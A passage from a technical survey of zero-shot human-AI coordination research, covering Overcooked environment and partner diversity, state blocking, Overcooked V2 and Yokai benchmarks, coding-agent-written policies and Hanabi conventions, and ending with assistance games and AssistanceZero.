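The second stage combines the two objectives from before:

$$J_{\text{CECP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; \pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi'; m)\right].$$

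This makes learning harder, because a surprising event may be due to the partner or to the kitchen. Jha and colleagues had tried a combination of this kind, pairing their agent with an E3T-style partner that acted at random half the time, but the agent's cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They thought the random partner made training too noisy, and that a larger network and longer training might have helped.

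Zhang and colleagues used competent partners and gave the agent a second task, which is to predict what the game will look like one step later. One part of the network, the encoder $q$, summarises the game so far, $\tau_{0:t}$, as a list of numbers. Another part, $p$, uses this summary and the agent's own action $a_t$ to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$. The prediction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\left(s_{t+1} \mid q(\tau_{0:t}), a_t\right)\right],$$

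and training maximises $J_{\text{CECP}} - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. The next state depends on the partner's action as well as the agent's. To predict whether a pot will contain another onion, for example, the network has to anticipate whether the partner will put one in. The agent then chooses its actions from the same summary. Without the prediction task, its cross-play score was clearly lower.

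For the Overcooked tests, Zhang and colleagues generated training kitchens with Jha and colleagues' program. They tested the agent in the five original kitchens and 100 generated ones, none of which it had trained in. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average cross-play score in both sets, and its agent also did best with human proxies in the original kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in the 100 generated ones.

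The team then recruited 73 people and assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six AI partners, in random order. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five, including Cross-Environment Cooperation and three methods that build varied partner populations. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

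The comparison left out E3T, which had scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' study, so it doesn't show which of the two methods would score higher. Training six partners and the final agent for 3 billion steps each takes 21 billion steps in total, seven times as many as training one cross-environment agent. Jha and colleagues' agent was still improving when they stopped training it, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

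There is some evidence that the new agent adjusts to its partner. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal summary whether it was playing with an early, middle or final version of a partner, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. The same test didn't work on the cross-environment agent. When they applied the test to games with people, the players' estimated skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.

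The estimate also matched differences in the agent's behaviour. In one position in Coordination Ring, the top pot holds two onions and the nearer right-hand pot holds one. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot and leave the last one to the partner. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the top pot and complete that soup itself. So far, the researchers have found that the summary captures a partner's general skill but not detailed intentions.

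Zhang and colleagues write that nobody had successfully combined varied partners with varied environments before. Two earlier projects make that doubtful. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained with earlier versions of itself in 6,000 generated kitchens. For each partner, the method stores the kitchens where the pair scores lowest and returns to those combinations more often.

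You et al. adapted this from MAESTRO, a method for competitive games that picks combinations by regret, which here means the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's actual reward. When agents were tested with a human proxy in five new kitchens, picking combinations by low reward had worked better than picking them by regret. But a low reward may just mean that a kitchen is impossible, so the team had to check that a cook could reach every object.

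Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, avoid choosing hopeless combinations in another way. They create partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions in varying proportions, and play several games with each combination of partner and kitchen. If $R$ is the reward in these games, the agent trains on the combinations with the highest

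$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Mean}(R)^2}.$$

This ratio is high when the pair sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which is when the agent has most to learn, and low when the result is nearly the same every time. The method outperformed competing methods in the team's own Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, where the training kitchens differ from the test kitchens. Zhang and colleagues' additions to these projects are the prediction task and the population of partners that trained in many kitchens.

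### Virtual changes to a single environment

Generating new environments requires control over the environment, which a designer may not have. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee et al., 2026) presents State-Blocked Coordination, which instead makes partners behave as if part of the environment were blocked. In Coordination Ring, for instance, a partner learns to go counterclockwise if the clockwise route is blocked, though the kitchen itself doesn't change.

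In the simplest version, the method picks a set $B$ of *blocked states* and subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ whenever a partner enters one:

$$\tilde{R}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}) = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}) - \alpha\, \mathbf{1}[s_{t+1} \in B].$$

In practice, the penalty increases gradually as the partner approaches a blocked state. Two policies learn at the same time. The partner policy plays with copies of itself, observes which states are blocked, and learns the best way around them. The main policy receives the ordinary reward and doesn't observe the blocked states. It trains half the time with a copy of itself and half with the partner policy, so it encounters partners that take many different routes for reasons it can't observe.

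Some states are essential. A partner that avoids the only plate pile will never serve a soup, and practising with it is a waste of time. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much reward is lost by blocking a state $b$, call this loss $\Delta V(b)$, and choose states with probability

$$P(b) \propto \exp\left(-\beta\, \Delta V(b)\right).$$

At the start of training, $\beta$ is 0 and every state is equally likely to be chosen. $\beta$ then rises to 1. At that value, if blocking one state loses 2 more points than blocking another, the first is about one-seventh as likely to be chosen.

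The table shows average cross-play scores between training runs. In Multi-Destination Spread, four agents have to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and each can become a convention.

| Method | Multi-Destination Spread | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 77 | 41 | 32 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 236 | 166 | 107 | 140 |
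| Cross-Environment Cooperation | not tested | 175 | 52 | 81 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 957 | 316 | 168 | 160 |

Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies in Multi-Destination Spread, so nearly all the points they lost with other partners were due to incompatible conventions. State blocking removed most of that loss. In a study with 40 people, state blocking also scored highest in all five original kitchens. It trained for 30 million steps, one hundredth as many as Cross-Environment Cooperation.

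The comparison favours state blocking, however, because the method trains a specialist in the same kitchen where it is tested, and Kang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen. The method also borrows random actions and partner prediction from E3T, but these alone don't explain its success, since the score in Counter Circuit dropped from 168 to 38 when the team removed the partners with blocked states. The results show that imaginary changes to an environment can produce useful partners, but not that the agent could work in any other environment.

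### How new the new environments are

Jha et al. and Zhang et al. use a formal model in which environments differ only in their starting state. The actions, their effects and the reward are always the same. In Overcooked, pots, counters and cooks may be in new places, but two cooks still make the same soup with the same six actions. The human participants in both studies also played only in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, two layouts whose walls had appeared in the agents' training.

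In practice, moving to a new workplace often changes more than this. A new kitchen may serve a different dish, contain a tool the agent has never used, or have a third cook. In Dual Destination, a second way to earn the reward cut the cross-environment agent's score by more than half, even though the rules were fixed. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to be limited by the variety of its training partners and environments.

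Designers could add recipes, tools and extra cooks to the training distribution, but only those they think of in advance. None of these agents can read a recipe or be told that the menu has changed, which is one reason to consider partners built on language models.

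## Language models as partners

Language models can read recipes, rulebooks and instructions, so they may be able to handle two tasks that most earlier methods fail at. The first is forming a convention during play. For example, two drivers who meet every morning on a narrow road can guess on the first day and then keep to whatever worked. The second is following a convention that the partners agreed on in words beforehand, as when Hanabi players settle what their hints will mean, which they often do before a game.

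An agent trained by off-belief learning can't form a convention during play, because it interprets its partner's past actions as if they were random. CooT and TALENTS adjust to a partner, but mainly by matching it to styles from training. None of these agents can use a written agreement, since they learn only from rewards and recorded actions.

### Two tests that seemed to need new methods

Gessler and colleagues built Overcooked V2 because most failures in the original kitchens had little to do with conventions. When agents started their self-play games from situations recorded in cross-play, their average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination.

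In Overcooked V2, each cook sees only the nearby squares, and the kitchen asks for a randomly chosen recipe that only one cook can see. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one costs 20, so a cook who guesses between two recipes earns nothing on average. The six test kitchens are of three kinds, which differ in how the cooks can share what they know:

- In Grounded Coordination, a button shows the recipe to the other cook for a few steps and costs 5 points.
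- In Demo Cook, there is no button, but the informed cook can put the first ingredient in the pot, which shows the other cook what to add.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the cooks have neither, but they can see whether a delivery was correct. The informed cook can send a signal, for example by leaving an object on a counter, and the two have to work out what it means.

Ordinary self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 in these kitchens when paired with copies of themselves, but between −81 and 40 with agents from other training runs. They had learned private codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. When agents started from recorded situations, every cross-play score in the Grounded and Test-Time kitchens was still below zero. Other-play scored between −11 and 62, and Fictitious Co-Play scored between 1 and 46 with a fairly small population. Gessler and colleagues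 concluded that adapting to a partner during play "requires fundamentally new methods".

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2026) turns the card game Yōkai into a test in which two to four players sort face-down cards into connected groups of one colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on the board. A hint can show several colours and may be false, so players learn a lot from each other's moves. Suppose Alice knows that a card is blue, and she sees Bob look at it and at a second card, then put the two side by side. She can conclude that the second card is also blue, provided that Bob moves cards for the reason she thinks he does.

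Instead of looking at cards, a player may end the game. If each colour then forms one group, the team scores

$$S = 5F + 2U + C - W,$$

where $F$ is the number of hint cards still face down, $U$ the number turned over but not placed, and $C$ and $W$ the numbers placed correctly and wrongly. With two players and nine cards there are four hint cards. A team that places all four correctly and wins scores 4, while a team that wins with two placed correctly and two still face down scores 12. If any colour is still scattered, the score is negative. Players therefore have to judge when they know enough between them to stop.

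In the easiest version, agents can always see the colours of the cards they have already looked at. Self-play agents averaged 7.5 in this version when paired with copies of themselves, and 1.6 when paired with agents from other training runs. When they ended a game early, they won 92% of the time with a copy and 50% with an unfamiliar partner. High entropy, which had almost closed this gap in Hanabi, reached 4.1 across runs. Other-play reached 4.8, and off-belief learning at most 2.8. With 16 cards, or with nine cards that agents had to remember, the agents Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested hardly learned to play. Five people who played 25 games from memory averaged 5.7, which the team offers only as a rough illustration.

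### Earlier attempts with language models

Before language models could play such games well, they could help choose a convention. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which five balls are each worth 1 point or −1. Alice sees the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who can't see them, either picks up a ball or quits. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1. Agents trained by self-play can settle on any code for Alice's numbers, but a person would expect Bob to take the ball she names and to quit when she repeats a number.

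Their method, InstructRL, starts from a written instruction such as "select the same number as Alice". A simple program describes the current situation and each possible action in words. From these descriptions, a language model estimates a probability $p_{\text{LLM}}$ for each action, given the instruction. The agent then learns by self-play, but whenever it picks the best next action, it uses

$$a' = \arg\max_a \left[Q(\tau^i, a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid \tau^i)\right],$$

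where $Q$ is the expected reward after the private history $\tau^i$. If several actions promise the same reward, even a small $\lambda$ decides between them. This resembles the use of an anchor policy in Diplomacy, except that the anchor comes from a sentence instead of thousands of human games.

The language model doesn't have to play well. A model with about 6 billion parameters couldn't work out when Bob should quit, but the agent could learn that from the reward. In Hanabi, different instructions produced equally strong agents that played differently, and Hu and Sadigh found that people coordinated significantly better with an agent when they knew its instruction. However, every new instruction requires a new training run.

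Later language models could choose actions themselves. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in nine small games, each built around one coordination problem. *Text agents*, which read a description of the game and chose one action at a time, did badly. So did *code agents*, which wrote a complete policy as a program in a single attempt.

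In the cat and dog game, one of the games tested, Alice can secure 5 points by paying to show Bob the animal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, instead turned the light on for a cat, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the light to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model called its own code the natural one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. Otherwise it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was.

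Many code agents tried to use alphabetical order, putting "cat" before "dog" and, mistakenly, "on" before "off", so a light that was on meant a cat. Other programs treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gives the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). But names sometimes helped. In one game where older methods settle for a safe, lower payoff, separately written programs almost always matched letters to numbers in order and earned more.

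Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same written principle, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*. Under this principle, agents should avoid any plan that depends on a code that an equivalent code could replace. Text agents based on GPT-5.2 then failed less often in five of the nine games, and those based on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in six. But the principle also led agents to keep choosing the safe option in games where the partners needed to form a convention during play.

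More capable models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, usually chose the safe option in the cat and dog game, while a version with about 70 times as many parameters did not. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol showed Bob the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 showed him the animal more often when it reasoned longer.

### Programs written by coding agents

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much better results with newer models and a different procedure. They used *coding agents*, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each run went as follows:

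1. The agent reads a description of the rules, the reward, and what each player can see and do. It has no access to the internet or to the game's source code.
2. Its instructions are to write a policy that will work with partners from independent runs, without relying on a private convention.
3. It writes a program and has the program play with a copy of itself.
4. It revises the program for up to two hours, and logs the reason for each change and the result.
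5. It hands in the version that it expects to do best with unfamiliar partners, even if another version scored higher in self-play.

Each model did this six times per game, with differently worded instructions each time. Chirra and colleagues then ran 1,024 games for each pairing of the finished programs. The partner in these games is a finished program, not the language model, although it has a memory and can respond to what happens.

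The table shows average cross-play scores between runs in Overcooked V2. GPT-5.6 Luna is a weaker model than the four below it.

| Method | Demo Simple | Demo Wide | Grounded Simple | Grounded Ring | Test-Time Simple | Test-Time Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 | 40 | −55 | −12 | −81 | −30 |
| Self-play from recorded situations | 112 | 60 | −17 | −16 | −55 | −12 |
| Other-play | 47 | 62 | 4 | −9 | −3 | −11 |
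| Fictitious Co-Play | 1 | 13 | 46 | 6 | 6 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85 | 110 | 82 | 105 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 174 | 162 | 129 | 133 | 155 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 197 | 193 | 130 | 130 | 168 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 191 | 211 | 137 | 150 | 155 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 196 | 203 | 134 | 130 | 172 | 218 |

The four stronger models beat every older method in every kitchen, usually by more than 80 points. In Grounded Simple, their programs scored slightly less with their own copies than ordinary self-play agents did (134–149 against 154). This is expected, because the programs give up points to press the button instead of using a free private code. The Test-Time results are the most surprising, because Gessler and colleagues had called for new methods for these kitchens. Some gaps remain there, such as in Test-Time Wide, where Opus 5's programs scored 209 with their own copies but only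 120 with programs from other runs.

Programs from different models also worked together. In every version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai that Chirra and colleagues tested, the pairings between models beat the best earlier cross-play score, and Astra paired with Fable did best.

The next table gives scores for two-player Yokai, first with the program's own copy and then across runs.

| Method | 9 cards, colours stay visible | 9 cards, from memory | 16 cards, colours stay visible |
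|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 / 1.6 | not reported | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| High entropy | 7.5 / 4.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Other-play | 6.6 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 / 4.7 | 4.9 / 4.3 | 6.3 / 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 6.1 / 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 / 7.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 8.2 / 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 7.1 / 6.9 | 8.4 / 8.0 |

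The first column is the fairest test of coordination, where the best programs lead other-play by about 2.5 points. The other two columns also measure other skills. A program can store the colours it has seen, which is easy to write in code but hard for a neural network to learn from rewards. This stored record also weakens the comparison with the human average of 5.7, since the people had to remember the cards.

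The programs still play cautiously. With 16 cards, a team that never ends the game early and places every hint correctly scores 7, so an average of 8 shows little early stopping. One of Astra's programs for this version uses its partner's moves to guess colours, but ends the game only when it is certain of every colour without those guesses.

### How one program forms a convention

One of Astra's programs for Test-Time Simple shows how two partners can agree on a code while they play. The sender sees the recipe and can leave markers on the counters, which give it four possible signals. For each signal $s$, it remembers which soup the cook started after seeing it. It then sends the signal with the lowest cost:

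$$\text{cost}(s) = \begin{cases} r_s & \text{if } s \text{ led to the soup it now wants,} \\ 10 + 4n_s + r_s & \text{if it doesn't know how the cook reads } s, \\ 100 + 4n_s + r_s & \text{if } s \text{ led to the other soup.} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of times the sender has tried the signal, and $r_s$ is a default ranking from 0 to 3 that depends on the recipe.

The four untested signals start with penalties of 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the sender uses the one with the lowest penalty. If the cook starts the right soup, that signal's penalty drops to 0 and the sender keeps using it. If the pot stays empty for 32 steps, the penalty rises to 14 and the sender tries the second signal. If the cook starts the wrong soup, the penalty rises to 104, but the sender now knows how to ask for the other soup and will use that signal the next time the other recipe comes up. If the cook later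 reverses its reading of a signal, the sender discards what it has learned and starts again.

The cook's half of the program also adjusts. Normally, a new signal after a delivery means a new recipe. But if the signal changes well after the last delivery, when ingredients are already in the pot, the cook treats the change as a correction and revises its reading of the signal. It can then put the unwanted soup aside instead of delivering it and losing 20 points.

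### Hanabi with and without written conventions

For the task of following a convention stated in words, Chirra and colleagues used the H-Group conventions, which many online Hanabi players follow. Level 1, the simplest set, takes up several pages of explanations and examples. Its central idea is that a hint means either "play this card" or "save this card". Players normally discard their oldest unhinted card, called the *chop*. A hint that includes the chop can mean "save this card", for instance if it is the last copy of a card the team still needs. Other hints usually mean that the player should play the newest card the hint has just pointed out.

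Suppose the team has played red, green and blue up to 3, yellow up to 4 and purple up to 2. Alice gives Bob a number hint that identifies a single 4, which isn't his chop. Bob should conclude that his card is the red, green or blue 4, because those are the only 4s that can be played now.

The table shows two-player scores for programs written with and without the Level 1 guide. Will-Hanabi follows the same conventions and scores 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself.

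| Model | Guide | With own copy | Across runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| | yes | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| | yes | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| | yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
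| Claude Fable 5.1 | no | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| | yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

With the guide, all four models scored within three points of Will-Hanabi's score with itself when they were paired with Will-Hanabi, whereas no agent trained without conventions had scored above 6 with that partner. The guide made little difference to scores with the human-trained bots, and the programs by Opus 5 and Fable scored slightly lower with the guide than without it. This may be because the people whose games were used to train the bots followed other conventions, or followed these loosely.

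Turning the guide into a working program takes a capable model. When paired with copies of themselves, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.82 without the guide and 1.54 with it.

Written conventions also produced a move that self-play had not found. In a *finesse*, Alice gives Carol a hint to play a red 2 although nobody has laid the red 1. Bob sees that the hint makes no sense unless he holds the red 1, so he plays his newest card even though nobody has given him a hint about it. In three-player games, Astra's programs completed 32% of the available finesses with the guide and none without it. Will-Hanabi completed 48%.

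### Steering self-play towards the program's choices

The programs play Hanabi less skillfully than the best neural networks, scoring at most 21.1 across runs while those networks score above 24. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to code everything that a long series of hints and plays implies about hidden cards. A neural network can learn these implications from billions of practice moves, but it cannot read a guide.

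Their hybrid method combines the two. A network trains in self-play with the high-entropy method, and at every decision the program computes which action it would take in the same position. If $a^i_{t,\text{code}}$ is that action, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi^i_\theta(a^i_{t,\text{code}} \mid \tau^i_t)\right],$$

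where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$ is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the reward rises. The second term penalises the network for giving the program's action a low probability. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value that Chirra and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.02 if the network gives that action a probability of 90%, and about 0.46 if it gives it 10%. The network can therefore depart from the program where this earns enough, but has a reason to keep the program's conventions where several codes would work equally well.

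| Policy | With own copy | Across runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's programs with the guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Fable | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The hybrids play almost as well with each other as the best earlier agents do. They also have the highest scores with both kinds of human-like partner, and they score higher with Will-Hanabi than Will-Hanabi does with a copy of itself. The hybrid doesn't have this last advantage in five-player games, where it scored 20.03 with Will-Hanabi, compared with 20.91 for Will-Hanabi playing only with copies of itself.

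InstructRL also steers self-play with a language model, but it has to query the model about individual actions. In the hybrid method, the model writes the program once, and running the program during training takes very little compute.

### Whether general capability makes new methods unnecessary

Chirra and colleagues conclude that progress in general-purpose language models was enough to meet the challenges posed by Overcooked V2 and Yokai. The case for this is strong. Nobody designed the coding agents for coordination, and more capable models performed better. Even when Astra had only one attempt to write a program, as in the study of small games, its programs beat the best older method in nine of ten environments, all but Hanabi. Revision improved on the first draft in all 30 comparisons across three models.

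Capable models wrote compatible programs because their instructions described the problem of unfamiliar partners, which researchers had spent years working out. When Chirra and colleagues instead told the same models to maximise only their self-play score, the more capable ones had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they were better at finding private codes.

The programs also rely on ideas from the earlier methods. One of Fable's cooks tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals and updates their probabilities after each delivery, which is type inference. In another run, Fable wrote several partners with different codes and speeds to test its program against, similar to how Fictitious Co-Play trains with a varied population. The model selected these ideas and fitted them to the game, which used to take a research project.

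The older methods may also look worse than they are. Chirra and colleagues tested two population methods, GAMMA and the maximum entropy method, in Overcooked V2. With other partners, neither scored above 17, except that the maximum entropy method scored 83 in one kitchen. But both did almost as badly with copies of themselves. These agents had hardly learned to cook, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the methods coordinate. The comparison also leaves out CooT and TALENTS, which were designed to adapt to a partner.

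The programs may agree because the models that wrote them have similar training. Two runs of one model share the same training, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. Hu and colleagues left such shared context out of their definition of zero-shot coordination, but the coding agents could use it. The agents also all received the same recipe numbering and map directions. One of Fable's senders stands on the left for recipe 0 and on the right for recipe 1, a choice that any reader of left-to-right text might make. Chirra and colleagues reworded the instructions for each run, but shuffling the numbering and directions would be a stricter test.

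The team tested whether the models remembered Overcooked V2. Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens or describe the problems they pose. Fable and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, though no model could draw one exactly. Since Astra's programs did about as well as Fable's, recalling the benchmark can't explain much of the result. The evidence against recall is weaker in Hanabi, where the four models the team questioned already knew 83–89% of the Level 1 conventions. This knowledge probably helps explain why Fable's programs scored 14.87 with Will-Hanabi without having seen the guide.

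The team also designed two new kitchens that no model could have seen. When agents from different runs were paired there, Astra's programs scored 66 and 77, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play. This rules out memorised layouts as the explanation, but not shared habits, because the rules and the way of describing the kitchen stayed the same. When paired with their own copies, self-play agents outscored Astra's programs in only one kitchen (90 to 74, against 80 to 81 in the other), so the programs' compatibility came with little loss of skill.

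Language models learned many of their shared habits from people, so these habits are not a defect when the partner is a person. But they make cross-play between programs overstate how well the programs would work with people, because two language models may have more in common with each other than with a human player. The Hanabi scores suggest this, since without the guide, programs by Sol, Opus 5 and Astra all did worse with the human-trained bots than with one another.

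Programs written by a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored only 8 and 4 in the Test-Time kitchens and less than 1 in every version of Yokai. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote good programs for Overcooked V2 but often chose a private code in the cat and dog game, one of the small games. Chirra and colleagues didn't rerun the small games with coding agents, so it's unclear whether the newer procedure would fix these failures.

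None of their tests involved live human partners, and they warn against reading the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, the programs played only with other programs. In Hanabi, Will-Hanabi never misreads its own conventions or forgets a hint, though a person might. A direct test would repeat the experiment at the board game club, with players who have read the same Level 1 guide as the program.

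## Helping people whose goals the AI does not know

The coding agents that wrote programs for Overcooked V2 knew in advance what a correct or a wrong soup was worth. The designers of most other agents described so far also gave them the correct reward, so the agents only had to work out how to earn it with a partner. A person who wants help at home or at work usually can't write down a reward function, so the AI has to find out what the person wants while helping.

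### Assistance games

An older method called inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an AI shouldn't simply adopt the reward it infers. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself. They therefore describe the problem as a game for two players, now usually called an *assistance game*:

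$$(\mathcal{S},\; \mathcal{A}^H,\; \mathcal{A}^R,\; T,\; \Theta,\; R,\; P_0,\; \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ and $\gamma$ mean the same as in a Dec-POMDP. $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions available to the person and the AI, and $T$ here gives the probability of each next state. The game adds $\Theta$, the set of goals the person might have. It starts with a state and a goal $\theta$ drawn from $P_0$. Only the person sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.

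An assistance game is thus a common-payoff game with one piece of private information, $\theta$. This makes it easier to solve than the general problem Bernstein and colleagues studied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for one decision-maker, and that the AI needs to track only the current state and its own beliefs about $\theta$.

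The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Suppose a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts out considering every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

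Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found the same pattern. The person taught, and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

### Asking, waiting or acting

An AI that is unsure of the goal can ask, watch for a clue, or go ahead with its best guess. Suppose a person wants either tomato or onion soup and the AI will cook it. The right soup is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. The person is about to take a phone call, so the AI has to ask now or not at all. It has three options:

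- Asking interrupts the person, which costs 2 points, but always reveals the goal. It is worth 8.
- Waiting costs half a point. There is an even chance that the person will pick up an ingredient for the soup they want. Otherwise the AI has to guess.
- Acting at once means cooking the likelier soup.

If the AI gives the likelier soup a probability of $p$, acting is worth $10p$ and waiting is worth

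$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10p - 0.5 = 4.5 + 5p.$$

| Probability of the likelier soup | Ask | Wait | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **8** | 7 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | **8.5** | 8 |
| 95% | 8 | 9.25 | **9.5** |

The AI should ask if $p$ is below 0.7, wait if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and act if it is above 0.9. The answer changes if mistakes are easy to fix. If the person would notice a wrong ingredient and correct the AI with a loss of 3 points, acting would be worth $10p + 7(1-p) = 7 + 3p$. That is at least 8.5, so the AI should never ask. The person could also correct a wrong guess after the AI waits, so waiting would be worth $8 + 1.5p$. The AI should therefore wait if $p$ is below about 0.67 and act if it is higher.

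### Learning a goal and coordinating on it

Rohin Shah, who worked on the first Overcooked study with Carroll, argued in 2019 that a useful assistant has to learn what a person wants and coordinate with them. An AI helping a cook, for example, has to know which soup to make and keep out of the cook's way. Doing both at once was too hard for the deep reinforcement learning of the time except in very simple environments, so Shah recommended working on the parts separately. Researchers on assistance games had mostly studied how to learn preferences and left out coordination, while the Overcooked study gave the AI the true reward and focused on coordination. Shah thought such work was necessary for building assistants through assistance games, though it was uncertain whether those games were the right approach.

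The objection is that the two parts interact. An AI updates its belief $b(\theta)$ after seeing the person take action $a^H$ in state $s$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

The formula contains $\pi^H$, the person's policy, so the AI can infer a goal from an action only if it assumes something about how people with different goals would behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that the change in the AI's beliefs depends on the person's entire policy, not just on the action the AI saw.

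In the soup example, suppose the person picks up an onion. Someone who is starting the soup wants onion soup. But someone who expects the AI to cook may be putting the onions away because they want tomato soup. If both habits are equally common, the AI learns nothing from the onion and loses half a point by waiting. If the AI assumes the wrong habit, it will cook the wrong soup whenever the person picks anything up. With $p = 0.8$, waiting is then worth 3.5 points, compared with 8 for acting at once. The AI can't learn this person's goal without knowing how the two of them divide the work.

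Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best pair of policies assumes somebody can program both players, which they call clearly infeasible. They left the question of how two independent players could coordinate to later work. In one of their simulations, a robot learned goals best when it expected the person to be fairly but not perfectly rational. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from what the person did, and one that expected perfect rationality couldn't distinguish between the many goals that lead to the same best route.

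Shah's division of labour can still be a good research strategy, because studies of how people coordinate when everyone knows the goal can supply the model of human behaviour that an assistant needs. However, these studies would miss how people act when they know that their partner is still learning.

### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved only assistance games with about ten or twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an AI share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake. They can't talk, so the AI has to infer the plan from what the person builds.

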